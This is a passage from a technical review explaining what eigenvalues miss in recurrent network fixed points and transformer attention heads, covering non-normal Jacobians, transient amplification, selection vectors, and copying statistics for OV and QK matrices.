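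Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, froze the memory, the recent activity history and the image features, so that a tick became a map from one state to the next. Repeating this map led to a fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. At those points, the Jacobian had a median spectral radius of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.95, while its operator norm had a median of 3.2 and a maximum of 74. Every eigenvalue therefore indicated decay, mostly very fast, but a typical Jacobian could more than triple the length of some disturbance in one tick. Hannagan confirmed this by moving the state slightly in the most amplified direction and measuring the result.

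Hannagan then compared the trained Jacobians with an untrained recurrence that received the same image features and with two null models: a Gaussian random matrix and the Jacobian with its entries shuffled.

| Matrix | Henrici departure | Operator norm divided by spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Jacobian | 0.99 | about 30 |
| Recurrence before training | 0.93 | about 7 |
| Trained entries, shuffled | 0.81 | about 13 |
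| Gaussian random matrix | 0.71 | about 2 |

The value of 30 comes from 60 Jacobians that Hannagan computed in full. A faster method on the larger sample gave about 24, which is the better figure to compare with the untrained value of 7.

Training clearly increased non-normality, though the departure from normality was already 0.93 beforehand. The change in the operator norm matters more. Before training, the norm was below 1 at every fixed point, so the network was strongly non-normal but couldn't amplify anything in one step.

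The shuffled matrices help explain the high ratio. The Jacobian has a few entries much larger than the rest, and these alone raise the ratio from about 2 to 13. Their arrangement raises it by another factor of about 2.3. Comparing the Jacobian with its shuffled versions may understate the effect of training, because shuffling keeps any unusually large entries that training created.

A stricter null model would keep the Jacobian's singular values and randomise its input and output directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a matrix with a few large singular values will usually look extremely non-normal even without a learned chain. Random matrix theory predicts that the spectral radius of such a matrix is about equal to the factor by which it typically stretches a random vector, which Hannagan puts at 0.07 for the trained Jacobian. The measured spectral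 radius is larger, at 0.15, so by this rough estimate the trained Jacobian is less non-normal than its singular values alone would suggest. A departure of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that training arranged the network's patterns into a chain.

### Amplification in small and large models

Hannagan repeated the measurements on two smaller Continuous Thought Machines, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The Henrici departures below are calculated from the share of each Jacobian's summed squared entries that Hannagan attributes to its eigenvalues.

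| Training data | Neurons | Henrici departure | Median spectral radius | Operator norm, median (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.49 (0.77) |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.36 (3.06) |
| ImageNet | 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 3.2 (74) |

All three networks are far from normal, and training raised the Henrici departure of the small ones from a starting value of about 0.84. But the MNIST network never amplified a disturbance in one tick, and the CIFAR-10 network could do so at only about a tenth of its fixed points. Henrici departures alone don't show this difference.

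Hannagan concludes that larger scale brings amplification. But the ImageNet model also had harder data, a different image encoder and a different way of choosing which pairs of neurons to track, so comparing these three networks cannot establish which difference caused the amplification.

### Does the amplification do anything?

Hannagan describes the ImageNet network's structure as balanced amplification, because its eigenvalues are stable and almost all of the Jacobian lies in its feedforward part. This structure might explain why Darlow and colleagues had earlier seen slow waves of activity travelling across the neurons with no outside signal driving them. If activity passes down a hidden chain, neurons near the start should peak before those near the end.

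The neurons did not peak in the order of their positions in the chain. Hannagan based each neuron's position on how much it contributes to each Schur pattern, and compared these positions with the times at which the neurons peaked. The median correlation over 16 images was −0.08. The correlation between position and phase in the wave was 0.01.

The waves instead followed the movement of the fixed point. The network's memory changes at every tick, which moves the fixed point, and the state follows one tick behind. Sorting the neurons by when their coordinates of the fixed point peak reproduced the wave, as expected if the state follows this closely. Hannagan argues that no single chain could organise the wave, because the Jacobian and its Schur form also change at every tick.

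The failed correlation does not rule out every chain, because a neuron's position in the chain depends partly on the order in which the software happened to list the eigenvalues.

Another of Hannagan's measurements tests more directly whether the network uses its amplification. At each tick, the state begins some distance from the current fixed point and moves towards it. If that displacement lay in the most amplified direction, the Jacobian would roughly triple it. In the median case, one tick reduced the distance to 11% of its previous value. Multiplying the displacement by the Jacobian gave almost the same figure, 10%. The network's main movement therefore makes little use of the amplified directions. A small part of the state that carries information about the image could still depend on them, and Hannagan leaves open what they do.

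A network's long-run growth rate and accuracy can also change greatly while its one-step amplification stays about the same. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to solve Sudoku puzzles by applying the same block repeatedly. When they removed the part of the training objective that rewarded the network for settling on its final state, the operator norm (the largest one-step amplification) stayed at about 5.6, but small disturbances went from shrinking by about 6% per step in the long run to growing by about 10%. Accuracy on harder puzzles than those used in training fell from 34% to 3%.

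### Removing the feedforward part

A more direct test is to remove non-normal connections from a trained network and see whether it still works. Dräger (2026) did this with small tanh networks in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*. Dräger put each recurrent matrix in Schur form, ordered the patterns from largest to smallest eigenvalue, and split them into a leading group, with eigenvalues at least 90% as large as the spectral radius, and a second group with the rest. Dräger then deleted links within or between the groups, which leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, and retested the network without retraining it.

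In one experiment, a 72-unit network read a sequence of eight symbols, each made of eight positive or negative values, and then had to keep replaying it. The intact network got every sign right over 128 steps, whereas guessing would get half of them right. The table shows the results after deleting links.

| Deleted links | Correct signs |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Within the remaining group | 100% |
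| Within the leading group | 88% |
| From the remaining group to the leading group | 64% |
| All of these | 62% |

The network therefore needed only some parts of its non-normal structure. Deleting all these links leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but makes the network perform much worse, so the eigenvalues alone cannot explain how the original network worked.

However, replaying a sequence does not require non-normality. Dräger also trained a network whose matrix was constrained to be normal, and it replayed the sequence perfectly too. Deleting links from a trained network shows what that network's solution depends on, but to find out what the task requires, researchers need to train a normal network for comparison, as Kerg and colleagues did with text.

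Other tasks depended on different links. Dräger trained three 64-unit networks on each of three more tasks and measured error as a fraction of the variation in the correct output, so always predicting the average would score 1. The intact networks had errors of about 0.01 or less. In networks generating sine waves, deleting links within the remaining group raised the error by 2.08. Deleting links from that group to the leading group raised it by 1.73, though these links made up only about 8% of the matrix's overall size. For a flip-flop task, the same two deletions raised the error by only 0.05 and 0.09.

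Harmless deletions are hard to interpret. These tasks are simple enough that the networks may use only a few directions, so deleting a link may do no harm because activity never reaches it. Dräger points out that the experiments cannot distinguish this case from one where the link carries activity that has no effect on the task.

A harmful deletion doesn't prove that the network uses amplification either. One pattern can drive another without making the signal larger, as in a delay line whose links all have strength 1. Deleting a link also changes the range of states the network visits, which can by itself disrupt a nonlinear network. A useful control is to change the matrix by the same amount in random directions. If that does much less damage, the particular links matter, but one would still need to check whether signals grow as they cross those links on real inputs.

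### Testing amplification directly

Researchers can also disturb the state in directions that the network should amplify. Qian and Pehlevan did this with networks trained to reproduce a summary of mouse motor cortex activity during a task in which the mice had to remember, over a delay, whether to respond left or right. After training, Qian and Pehlevan pushed the network's state during the delay in directions that normally contained little activity. These pushes reversed the final choice more often in networks trained with a higher relative penalty on activity. Those networks also had more strongly non-normal weights.

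*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* describes similar behaviour in networks fitted to recordings from the same brain area. Activity passes through strongly non-normal transients before settling into one of two stable states. An eigenvalue analysis at those states could explain how the network maintains a choice, but not why a small perturbation earlier in the delay can change it.

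Such tests show that amplification can influence the output. Comparing networks that differ in amplification but are otherwise as similar as possible can show whether it also helps. *DAGGER* (Ferguson, 2026) gives a method for constructing such networks by moving a network's largest weights to the existing connections that best form a forward path, without changing which connections exist or whether they excite or inhibit. The strictest form of the method also keeps the same set of weight sizes, up to a common factor. Ferguson scaled all the networks to have the same slowest decay rate and tested how well they detected a signal in noise. The rearranged networks detected it perfectly at about a tenth of the signal strength that networks built by other methods needed. Ferguson constructed these networks instead of training them, so the result shows that amplification can be useful, but not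 that training makes use of it.

A similar experiment on the Continuous Thought Machine could settle the question that Hannagan leaves open. At each tick, one could take the state's displacement from the fixed point, remove its component along the Jacobian's most amplified input directions, and let the network continue. As a control, one would remove an equally large component along other directions. If only the first change reduced accuracy, the network would be relying on its amplification. If neither did, the network would not need the amplification indicated by its operator norm of 3.2 to classify images.

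## What do eigenvalues miss at the fixed points of a recurrent network?

Researchers usually compute the eigenvalues of a nonlinear recurrent network's linearization at its fixed points. These eigenvalues don't show which inputs the network stores or what short-lived activity does before it fades.

### The standard method

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) describes the method for networks that run in continuous time, dx/dt = F(x), where F(x) is the velocity of the state x.

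1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it visits.
2. Starting from many of these states, search for states that minimise q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which is half the squared speed. A state with q = 0 is a fixed point. A state with a small but nonzero q is a slow point, where the network drifts too slowly to matter during the task.
3. Compute the Jacobian at each of these points.
4. Read its eigenvalues. In continuous time a mode decays if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative, persists if it is zero and grows if it is positive.

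The search finds saddles as well as stable fixed points. Saddles attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few, so running the network until it settles would find only the stable points.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. An input pulse could set each bit to +1 or −1. They searched for fixed points from 600 starting states and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions. When they gradually increased the size of a pulse, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then switched to a new memory.

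The eigenvalues identify the saddles but don't predict which memory a nearby state will reach. That depends on the left eigenvector w of the unstable mode. A small displacement δ from the saddle leads to one memory if wᵀδ is positive and to the other if it is negative. The right eigenvector gives only the line along which the state leaves. If the two eigenvectors differ, a displacement that points slightly towards one memory can lead to the other.

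The linear description is reliable where its first-order term exceeds both the leftover speed |F(x)| and the second-order term. This region can be large. Sussillo and Barak also trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. Its state circled far from the fixed points, but the first-order term was always at least twice the second-order term. The imaginary parts of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the required frequencies.

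### Which words a sentiment network stores

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. This is a line attractor, a continuous row of states, any of which the network can hold. Positive words push the state one way along the line and negative words push it the other. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for text with more than two classes. With three classes, the states the network can hold form a triangle.

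The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of the first word's contribution to it, and the next two keep about 17%. The longest time constant is hard to measure accurately because it corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999, so an error of 0.001 could halve it or make it infinite.

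To find out what enters the slowest mode, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used both kinds of eigenvector. A word x changes the state by Bx, where B is the Jacobian with respect to the input. After k more words, its remaining effect is the sum over all modes of

λᵢᵏ vᵢ (wᵢᵀBx).

For the slowest mode, λ is close to 1, so the input's contribution stays close to the right eigenvector v multiplied by wᵀBx. The value of wᵀBx had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral ones. The right eigenvector pointed along the line attractor. The left eigenvector w therefore determines how much each word changes the total, and the network stores that total along the right eigenvector. This calculation does not assume that the Jacobian is normal.

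The linear description explains the network but is too inaccurate to replace it. Its error in predicting the next state was about 10% of that state's length. A single word may move the state by less than that, so the error could be as large as the movement. The errors accumulated over many words, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the loss of accuracy came mainly from the approximation, not from a lack of expressive power in linear models.

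The number of slow modes depends on the architecture. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. To add up a noisy input, networks without gates used a single mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks such as LSTMs spread the sum over many modes. The researchers counted the modes by removing them one at a time, starting with the one with the smallest eigenvalue, and checking how well the rest predicted the network's response.

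Such counts need care when modes cancel. Suppose the earlier example A, with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8), receives the input (0, 1). Removing the faster-decaying mode after six steps nearly doubles the state's length instead of slightly reducing it.

### A selection vector that turns with context

Left eigenvectors became prominent in neuroscience through a study of how the brain ignores irrelevant information, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013). Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two monkeys to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a set of moving dots, depending on a cue. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in eye movements.

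Irrelevant evidence still reached this area. In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion moved the population's activity further than moderate relevant motion did, although only the relevant motion had much effect on the choice. The patterns of activity that represented choice, motion and colour were each the same in both contexts. In the second monkey, the results for motion were similar, but those for colour were ambiguous.

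Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task, with separate inputs for motion, colour and context. The network accumulated evidence along a line attractor. A pulse of evidence i eventually moves the state along such a line by s·i, where s is the left eigenvector of the persistent mode, which they called the selection vector. The selection vector changed direction with context, while the line kept its direction. The context input can change the direction of s because it moves the network to a different region of its state space, where the Jacobian is different.

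A small example in discrete time shows how this works. Let the state have three components: choice, motion and colour.

| | Motion context | Colour context |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix | (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Eigenvalues | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Persistent right eigenvector | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Selection vector | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

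In the motion context, a motion pulse (0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) after one step and (0.75, 0.25, 0) after two, and it approaches (1, 0, 0). A colour pulse of the same size halves at every step and never affects the choice. In the colour context, the roles reverse. The eigenvalues and the direction of the line are the same in both contexts, so neither shows which evidence the network is using.

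A normal Jacobian, such as a symmetric one, could not do this because its selection vector would point along the line, so the network could not rotate one without rotating the other. Evidence perpendicular to the line would also never influence the choice, but in the recordings the motion signal overlapped little with the choice pattern.

### Three ways to select the same evidence

A network can also make evidence count more by changing how the evidence enters. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, separated the possibilities. Write Δ for the difference between two contexts and a bar for the average over them. Then

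Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

The last term is the effect of turning the selection vector. Pagan and colleagues split the other term, the effect of changing the input, into two parts. The part of the input change that points along the line affects the choice immediately, while the perpendicular part affects it only after the network's dynamics have carried it onto the line. Turning the selection vector also affects the choice gradually. In the three-component example, a motion pulse starts with the same choice component in both contexts, and the difference between contexts grows to 0.5 after one step and 0.75 after two.

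Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and found that most relied mainly on turning the selection vector, though gradient descent may simply favour that solution. They could also build networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms, and all of these produced average activity similar to that recorded from animals. The monkey recordings are therefore compatible with a turning selection vector but do not establish it.

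The division between s and i also depends on the coordinates. Mante and colleagues described each unit by its activation, the value before the nonlinear function. In these coordinates, an external input always enters through the same weights, so i cannot change with context and any difference must come from s. Pagan and colleagues instead used firing rates, the values after the nonlinear function. Each unit's input is then multiplied by the slope of that function, which depends on context, so i can change too. The effect on the output is the same in both descriptions, but the share attributed to the selection vector s can differ. The finding about trained networks also held with firing rates.

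A network cannot turn its selection vector if its recurrent weight matrix has rank one. Such a matrix has the form mnᵀ. In firing-rate coordinates the slopes multiply its rows, which gives Dmnᵀ for some diagonal matrix D. The left eigenvector of the active mode points along n whatever D is, so the network has to select evidence by changing its inputs. Pagan and colleagues note that turning the selection vector requires a rank of at least two.

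The theory was tested on rats that judged either the location or the pitch of a series of sounds. If context acts gradually, it should change the influence of a sound just before the decision less than that of an earlier sound, because the later sound has little time to reach the line of fixed points. In recordings from seven rats, the speed at which context acted varied between animals, and even between location and pitch in the same animal. The theory predicts that the neural and behavioural measures of this speed are negatively correlated, and their correlation was −0.73. The animals performed the task about equally well, so the differences were in the transients.

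Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys and found two that performed equally well. One changed its recurrent dynamics with context and relied on transient amplification of the inputs, while the other relied on small contextual changes in the inputs themselves. A good fit from an amplifying model therefore doesn't prove that the brain amplifies its inputs.

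### Short-lived activity that changes the meaning of words

The line attractor in the sentiment networks adds up positive and negative words regardless of their order, so it could not explain how the networks handled phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that activity that soon decays handles these phrases. They studied a GRU, another gated recurrent network, trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words lowered its accuracy by about 4%, to near the level of a model that only counts words.

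Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the network's state off the line attractor, and the network responded differently to new words while the state returned over the next 5 to 10 words. Two dimensions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these displacements, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed these two dimensions from the state at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to context but still added up positive and negative words.

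They identified the modes involved in a network trained on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. They compared each displacement with the left eigenvectors of the Jacobian, then removed the component that excited a chosen mode. Removing one very fast-decaying mode eliminated the effect of "extremely" on the word "bad". Eliminating the effect of "not" required removing a pair of oscillating modes. An analysis that kept only the slow modes would have discarded the mode that "extremely" depended on.

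The eigenvalues of these modes show how long the effect lasts but not what it is. In a linear system the effects of successive inputs add up, so "not" would shift the final score by the same amount whether the next word was "good" or "bad". For "not" to reverse the effect of the next word, the input Jacobian B has to change with the state. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximated this change by multiplying the state's displacement by the next word. Three such terms captured 98% of the variation in B. Adding a similar mechanism to the word-counting model raised its accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%.

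These transients carry out a computation, but they are not evidence of transient amplification. After a modifier, the state's distance from the line decayed roughly exponentially, which can also happen with a normal Jacobian.

Other transients mattered much less. Two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 words made each word's effect on the output larger at first than in the long run, so words near the end of a review counted for more. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review let this extra effect fade, which lowered test accuracy by only 0.05%, or 20 reviews.

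### Loading a memory

In a non-normal network, pushing the state along a persistent mode's right eigenvector can be a very inefficient way to load a memory stored in that mode. Consider the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 0.8), which is A with its slower mode made fully persistent. The input (1, 0), which is the persistent pattern itself, keeps the first component at 1 forever. The input (0, 1), which is the same size, produces a first component of 5 after one step, 9 after two and 12.2 after three, and it approaches 25.

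As before, the best input for a long delay points along the left eigenvector, here (1, 25), and the best input for a short delay points along a right singular vector. Stroud and colleagues report in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding in the prefrontal cortex* (2023) that trained networks load memories along amplifying directions instead of the persistent one.

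Loading a memory this way would explain why the pattern of activity that represents it can change during a delay. In the example, the activity starts almost entirely in the second component and ends entirely in the first. A decoder fitted to the activity just after the input would fail later, even though the network has lost no information.

The gain also applies to noise, so random noise that is equally strong in both components enters the memory about 25 times as strongly as it would in a normal network. The ratio of signal to noise is 25 times higher than if the same network loaded the memory along (1, 0), but no higher than in a normal network with one persistent mode. The larger signal still helps if reading out the memory adds more noise.

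The memory is also more sensitive to errors in the weights. Changing the bottom-left entry from 0 to 0.001 moves the eigenvalue from 1 to about 1.022, so the stored value grows by about 2% per step. Random errors may do much less harm than the worst case. Sussillo and Barak added noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights of a 100-unit network that had to average its last two inputs. Its output drifted, but the mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average.

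### Leaving the linear region

These readings of the Jacobian all assume that the state stays close enough to the fixed point for the linear description to hold. Transient growth can break this assumption. The ratio of the neglected second-order term to the first-order term grows in proportion to the displacement, so if A amplifies a disturbance 13.5 times, the ratio also becomes 13.5 times as large. Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti argued in 2018 that a fixed point with stable eigenvalues may therefore be fragile.

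Adding one small nonlinear term to A gives an example:

x(t+1) = 0.9x + 5y

y(t+1) = 0.8y + 0.1x².

The Jacobian at (0, 0) is A, which has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, so the fixed point is stable. When x starts at 0, a disturbance of 0.0025 in y dies away, but one of 0.0027 makes the state grow without limit.

A normal matrix with the same eigenvalues as A multiplies the length L of the state by at most 0.9. If the nonlinear term adds no more than 0.1L², the next length is at most 0.9L + 0.1L², which is less than L whenever L is below 1. Every disturbance smaller than 1 therefore decays, a limit nearly 400 times as high as A's.

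The disturbance escapes because the nonlinear term feeds x back into y, which already drives x. The term 0.1x² has the same effect as a bottom-left matrix entry of 0.1x. As shown earlier, an entry of 0.004 is enough to move an eigenvalue of A to 1, and 0.1x reaches 0.004 when x is 0.04. The link from y to x amplifies a disturbance of about 0.0026 to almost 0.04. Doubling that link from 5 to 10 makes the smallest disturbance that escapes four times smaller.

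Noise can cause similar escapes. Poggialini and colleagues study an untrained model of excitatory and inhibitory populations, in which the active state is stable according to its eigenvalues. But when the number of neurons is finite, random fluctuations can push the network out of this state and trap it near the inactive one, so activity comes in irregular bursts. Poggialini and colleagues attribute this to the nearly parallel eigenvectors.

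Growth doesn't always carry a trained network out of a stable state. In tanh networks, the slopes fall as units saturate, which can weaken the links and stop the growth. Leaving a stable state can also be part of the task, as in the three-bit memory, where an input pulse has to push the state past a saddle. The eigenvalues at the stable state don't give the required pulse size. Finding it requires pushing the full nonlinear network by increasing amounts and seeing where it settles. Hannagan tested the Continuous Thought Machine with small displacements, which confirmed the predicted one-step growth but could not show how large a push its fixed points withstand.

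## Do positive eigenvalues show that an attention head copies?

Eigenvalues can mislead even when a network applies a matrix only once, as in an attention head. A head copies when attending to a token raises that token's score as a prediction. If its eigenvectors aren't perpendicular, a head can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to. Researchers nonetheless often take mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying.

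### The two matrices of an attention head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each head by two products of weight matrices.

The query-key (QK) matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends. If x is the residual stream at the current position and y is the stream at an earlier one, the head gives the earlier position the score xᵀW_QᵀW_Ky. It then turns its scores into positive weights that add up to 1. (These weights form the attention pattern, a separate matrix with eigenvalues of its own.)

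The output-value (OV) matrix, W_OW_V, determines what the head writes. Attending fully to y adds the vector W_OW_Vy to the current position.

To express the OV matrix in terms of tokens, researchers multiply it on the right by the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and on the left by the matrix that turns vectors into next-token scores. Column j of the result shows how attending to token j directly changes the score of every next token. Its diagonal entry is the change in token j's own score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need a summary.

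Eigenvalues are convenient because FG and GF have the same nonzero eigenvalues for any two matrices F and G that can be multiplied in both orders. A typical head works through only 64 dimensions, so a 64-by-64 matrix gives every nonzero eigenvalue of the 50,000-by-50,000 one. This shortcut doesn't work for singular values. If F has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and G has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then FG is zero but GF equals F, so the two products have different singular values even though all their eigenvalues are zero. Elhage and colleagues later found that their software had used the shortcut for a quantity that depends on singular values. The error had hidden some of the connections between heads in a two-layer model.

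### The copying test

For a positive eigenvalue of the token-by-token OV matrix, the combination of tokens that raises its own score usually has weights of both signs. It might be roughly "plural words minus singular words", with each group supporting itself and opposing the other. The usual summary of a head, for which Adhikari gives the formula, is

(sum of the eigenvalues) / (sum of their absolute values).

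This copying statistic is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every eigenvalue is negative. It is close to 0 for a large random matrix, because its eigenvalues lie evenly around zero. Elhage and colleagues applied the statistic to a one-layer model built only from attention heads and found that 10 of its 12 heads copied to a significant degree.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also uses eigenvalues to check its account of induction heads in a two-layer model. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came next, which requires an OV matrix that copies and a QK calculation that matches a token with itself. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary language statistics don't help, so in this case a behavioural test supports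 the conclusion drawn from the eigenvalues.

### Positive eigenvalues without copying

The token-by-token OV matrix M with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its copying statistic is 1, the highest possible. But attending to the first token adds the first column of M, (−1, −2), to the two tokens' scores, so the first token lowers its own score.

The cause is the same near-cancellation that produced transient amplification in earlier examples. The eigenvectors are (3, 2), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, and they lie only 11 degrees apart. The first token is a difference between them:

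(1, 0) = (3, 2) − 2 × (1, 1).

M leaves (3, 2) unchanged and doubles (1, 1), so it maps (1, 0) = (3, 2) − 2 × (1, 1) to (3, 2) − 4 × (1, 1) = (−1, −2). Neither mode changes sign, but the one with the negative weight doubles, which makes the first entry negative.

A token's probability can rise even when its score falls, because probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If these were the only two tokens, attending to the first would still raise its probability, since the second token's score falls further. In a large vocabulary whose other scores stay the same, both tokens would become less likely relative to the rest.

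The transpose of M more clearly fails to copy. It has rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4), so attending to the first token lowers that token's score by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The first token becomes less likely whatever else is in the vocabulary. M and its transpose have the same eigenvalues and diagonal, so neither property distinguishes the two heads.

M has real, positive eigenvalues but is not symmetric. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim in *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) that an OV matrix with such eigenvalues must be symmetric and positive definite, which is a stronger conclusion than the copying test draws.

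### The case for the copying statistic

Elhage and colleagues knew that such matrices exist but still used the statistic. Their main argument is that the eigenvalues of any matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. If all the eigenvalues are positive, tokens must raise their own scores on average, so the matrix is "copying on average". In M, the diagonal entries are −1 and 4, which average 1.5.

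They also had direct evidence of copying. Most diagonal entries in their models were positive, and they checked how often a token raised its own score more than any other token's. Both measures, and their own inspection of the matrices, agreed with the eigenvalues. They called the eigenvalue statistic quite strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

This is a reasonable defence of the statistic as a way to sort whole heads in those models. It gives much less support for claims about particular tokens. The average weights rare and common tokens equally, and a few large diagonal entries can outweigh many negative ones. Heads can also copy something broader than a token. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

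Once a head looks interesting, one can check its columns and behaviour directly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) does this for a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to. The paper tests the weights by checking whether each diagonal entry is the most negative in its column. This comparison would distinguish M from its transpose. On real text, in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

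### A stricter test that real heads can't pass

If a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues, every token raises its own score, as shown earlier, so the matrix cannot behave like M. hᵀMh measures how much a combination of tokens h raises its own score. For a real matrix that isn't symmetric, this quantity depends only on the symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, because the antisymmetric part contributes zero. A stricter test for copying is therefore whether the symmetric part has only positive eigenvalues. M fails this test because its symmetric part has eigenvalues 4.05 and −1.05.

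Taken literally, this test is too strict for almost any real head. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) proves that if a QK matrix passes through n dimensions and the model's vectors have at least 2n dimensions, the matrix's symmetric part normally has exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. O'Desky found this pattern in all 9,512 heads of 14 language models. The same algebra applies to OV matrices because they are also products that pass through few dimensions.

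The case n = 1 shows why the sizes of the eigenvalues matter more than their signs. The matrix uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1, reads the pattern v and writes the pattern u. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is t, the dot product of u and v, so the copying statistic is 1 for every positive t. The symmetric part has eigenvalues (1 + t)/2 and −(1 − t)/2. If t is 0.98, these are 0.99 and −0.01, and the head writes almost exactly what it reads. If t is 0.2, they are 0.6 and −0.4, and the two patterns are 78 degrees apart, so the head mostly writes something new even though its copying statistic is 1.

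A simple correction is to divide the trace by the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the symmetric part instead. This gives t for the one-dimensional head and 0.59 for M.

Counting negative eigenvalues has led to one doubtful explanation. O'Desky reports that Migliarini found 33 negative values among the 64 largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part of one GPT-2 head's QK matrix, and suggested that they caused the head's "self-suppressing" behaviour. But half of the nonzero eigenvalues are negative in every head O'Desky examined, regardless of the head's behaviour. Training does affect the sizes of the eigenvalues. The positive eigenvalues dominated in 57% of the heads and the negative ones in 14%, while the rest were nearly balanced.

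### Complex eigenvalues in the QK matrix

QK eigenvalues need extra care because they can depend on the basis used for the residual stream. An OV matrix W turns one vector into another, so if we write the residual stream as h = Vz, W becomes V⁻¹WV, which has the same eigenvalues. A QK matrix W combines two vectors into a score, so it becomes VᵀWV, whose eigenvalues may differ. Even rescaling one component can change them. Rotations and reflections preserve the eigenvalues, and these are the only changes of basis compatible with RMSNorm, so QK eigenvalues are still well defined for models that use it.

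The symmetric part of a QK matrix gives the same score when two vectors swap query and key roles. The score from the antisymmetric part changes sign, so this part can make one kind of content attend to another without the reverse. Since antisymmetric matrices have purely imaginary eigenvalues, complex eigenvalues look like a natural sign of directed attention. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested whether they add any information beyond the size of the antisymmetric part.

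Li computed two numbers for each head. The antisymmetric share is the Frobenius norm of the matrix's antisymmetric part divided by that of the whole matrix. The imaginary share is the sum of |Im λ| divided by the sum of |λ|. Random matrices with the same singular values as GPT-2's heads have an antisymmetric share of about 0.71 and an imaginary share of about 0.61, so a head with values like these is no more directed than a random matrix.

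In GPT-2, heads that attend to the previous token tended to have a higher antisymmetric share, and heads that attend to duplicates of the current token tended to have a lower one. Li had predicted that induction heads would also be directed, but they were more symmetric, probably because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already moved the necessary information, so the induction head only has to match similar information.

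Li then compared seven models with different ways of encoding position. GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo add a learned vector for each position. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which subtracts a larger penalty from the score as distance increases. Pythia and Llama use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The table's third column gives the correlation between imaginary share and attention to the previous token after accounting for the antisymmetric share. The last column ranks the heads within each model by imaginary share, with 100 the highest, and gives the median rank of the five heads that attend most to the previous token.

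| Model | Position encoding | Added correlation | Rank of top five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned | −0.21 | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 0.35 | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 0.20 | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.34 | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE, a quarter of dimensions | 0.35 | 89 |
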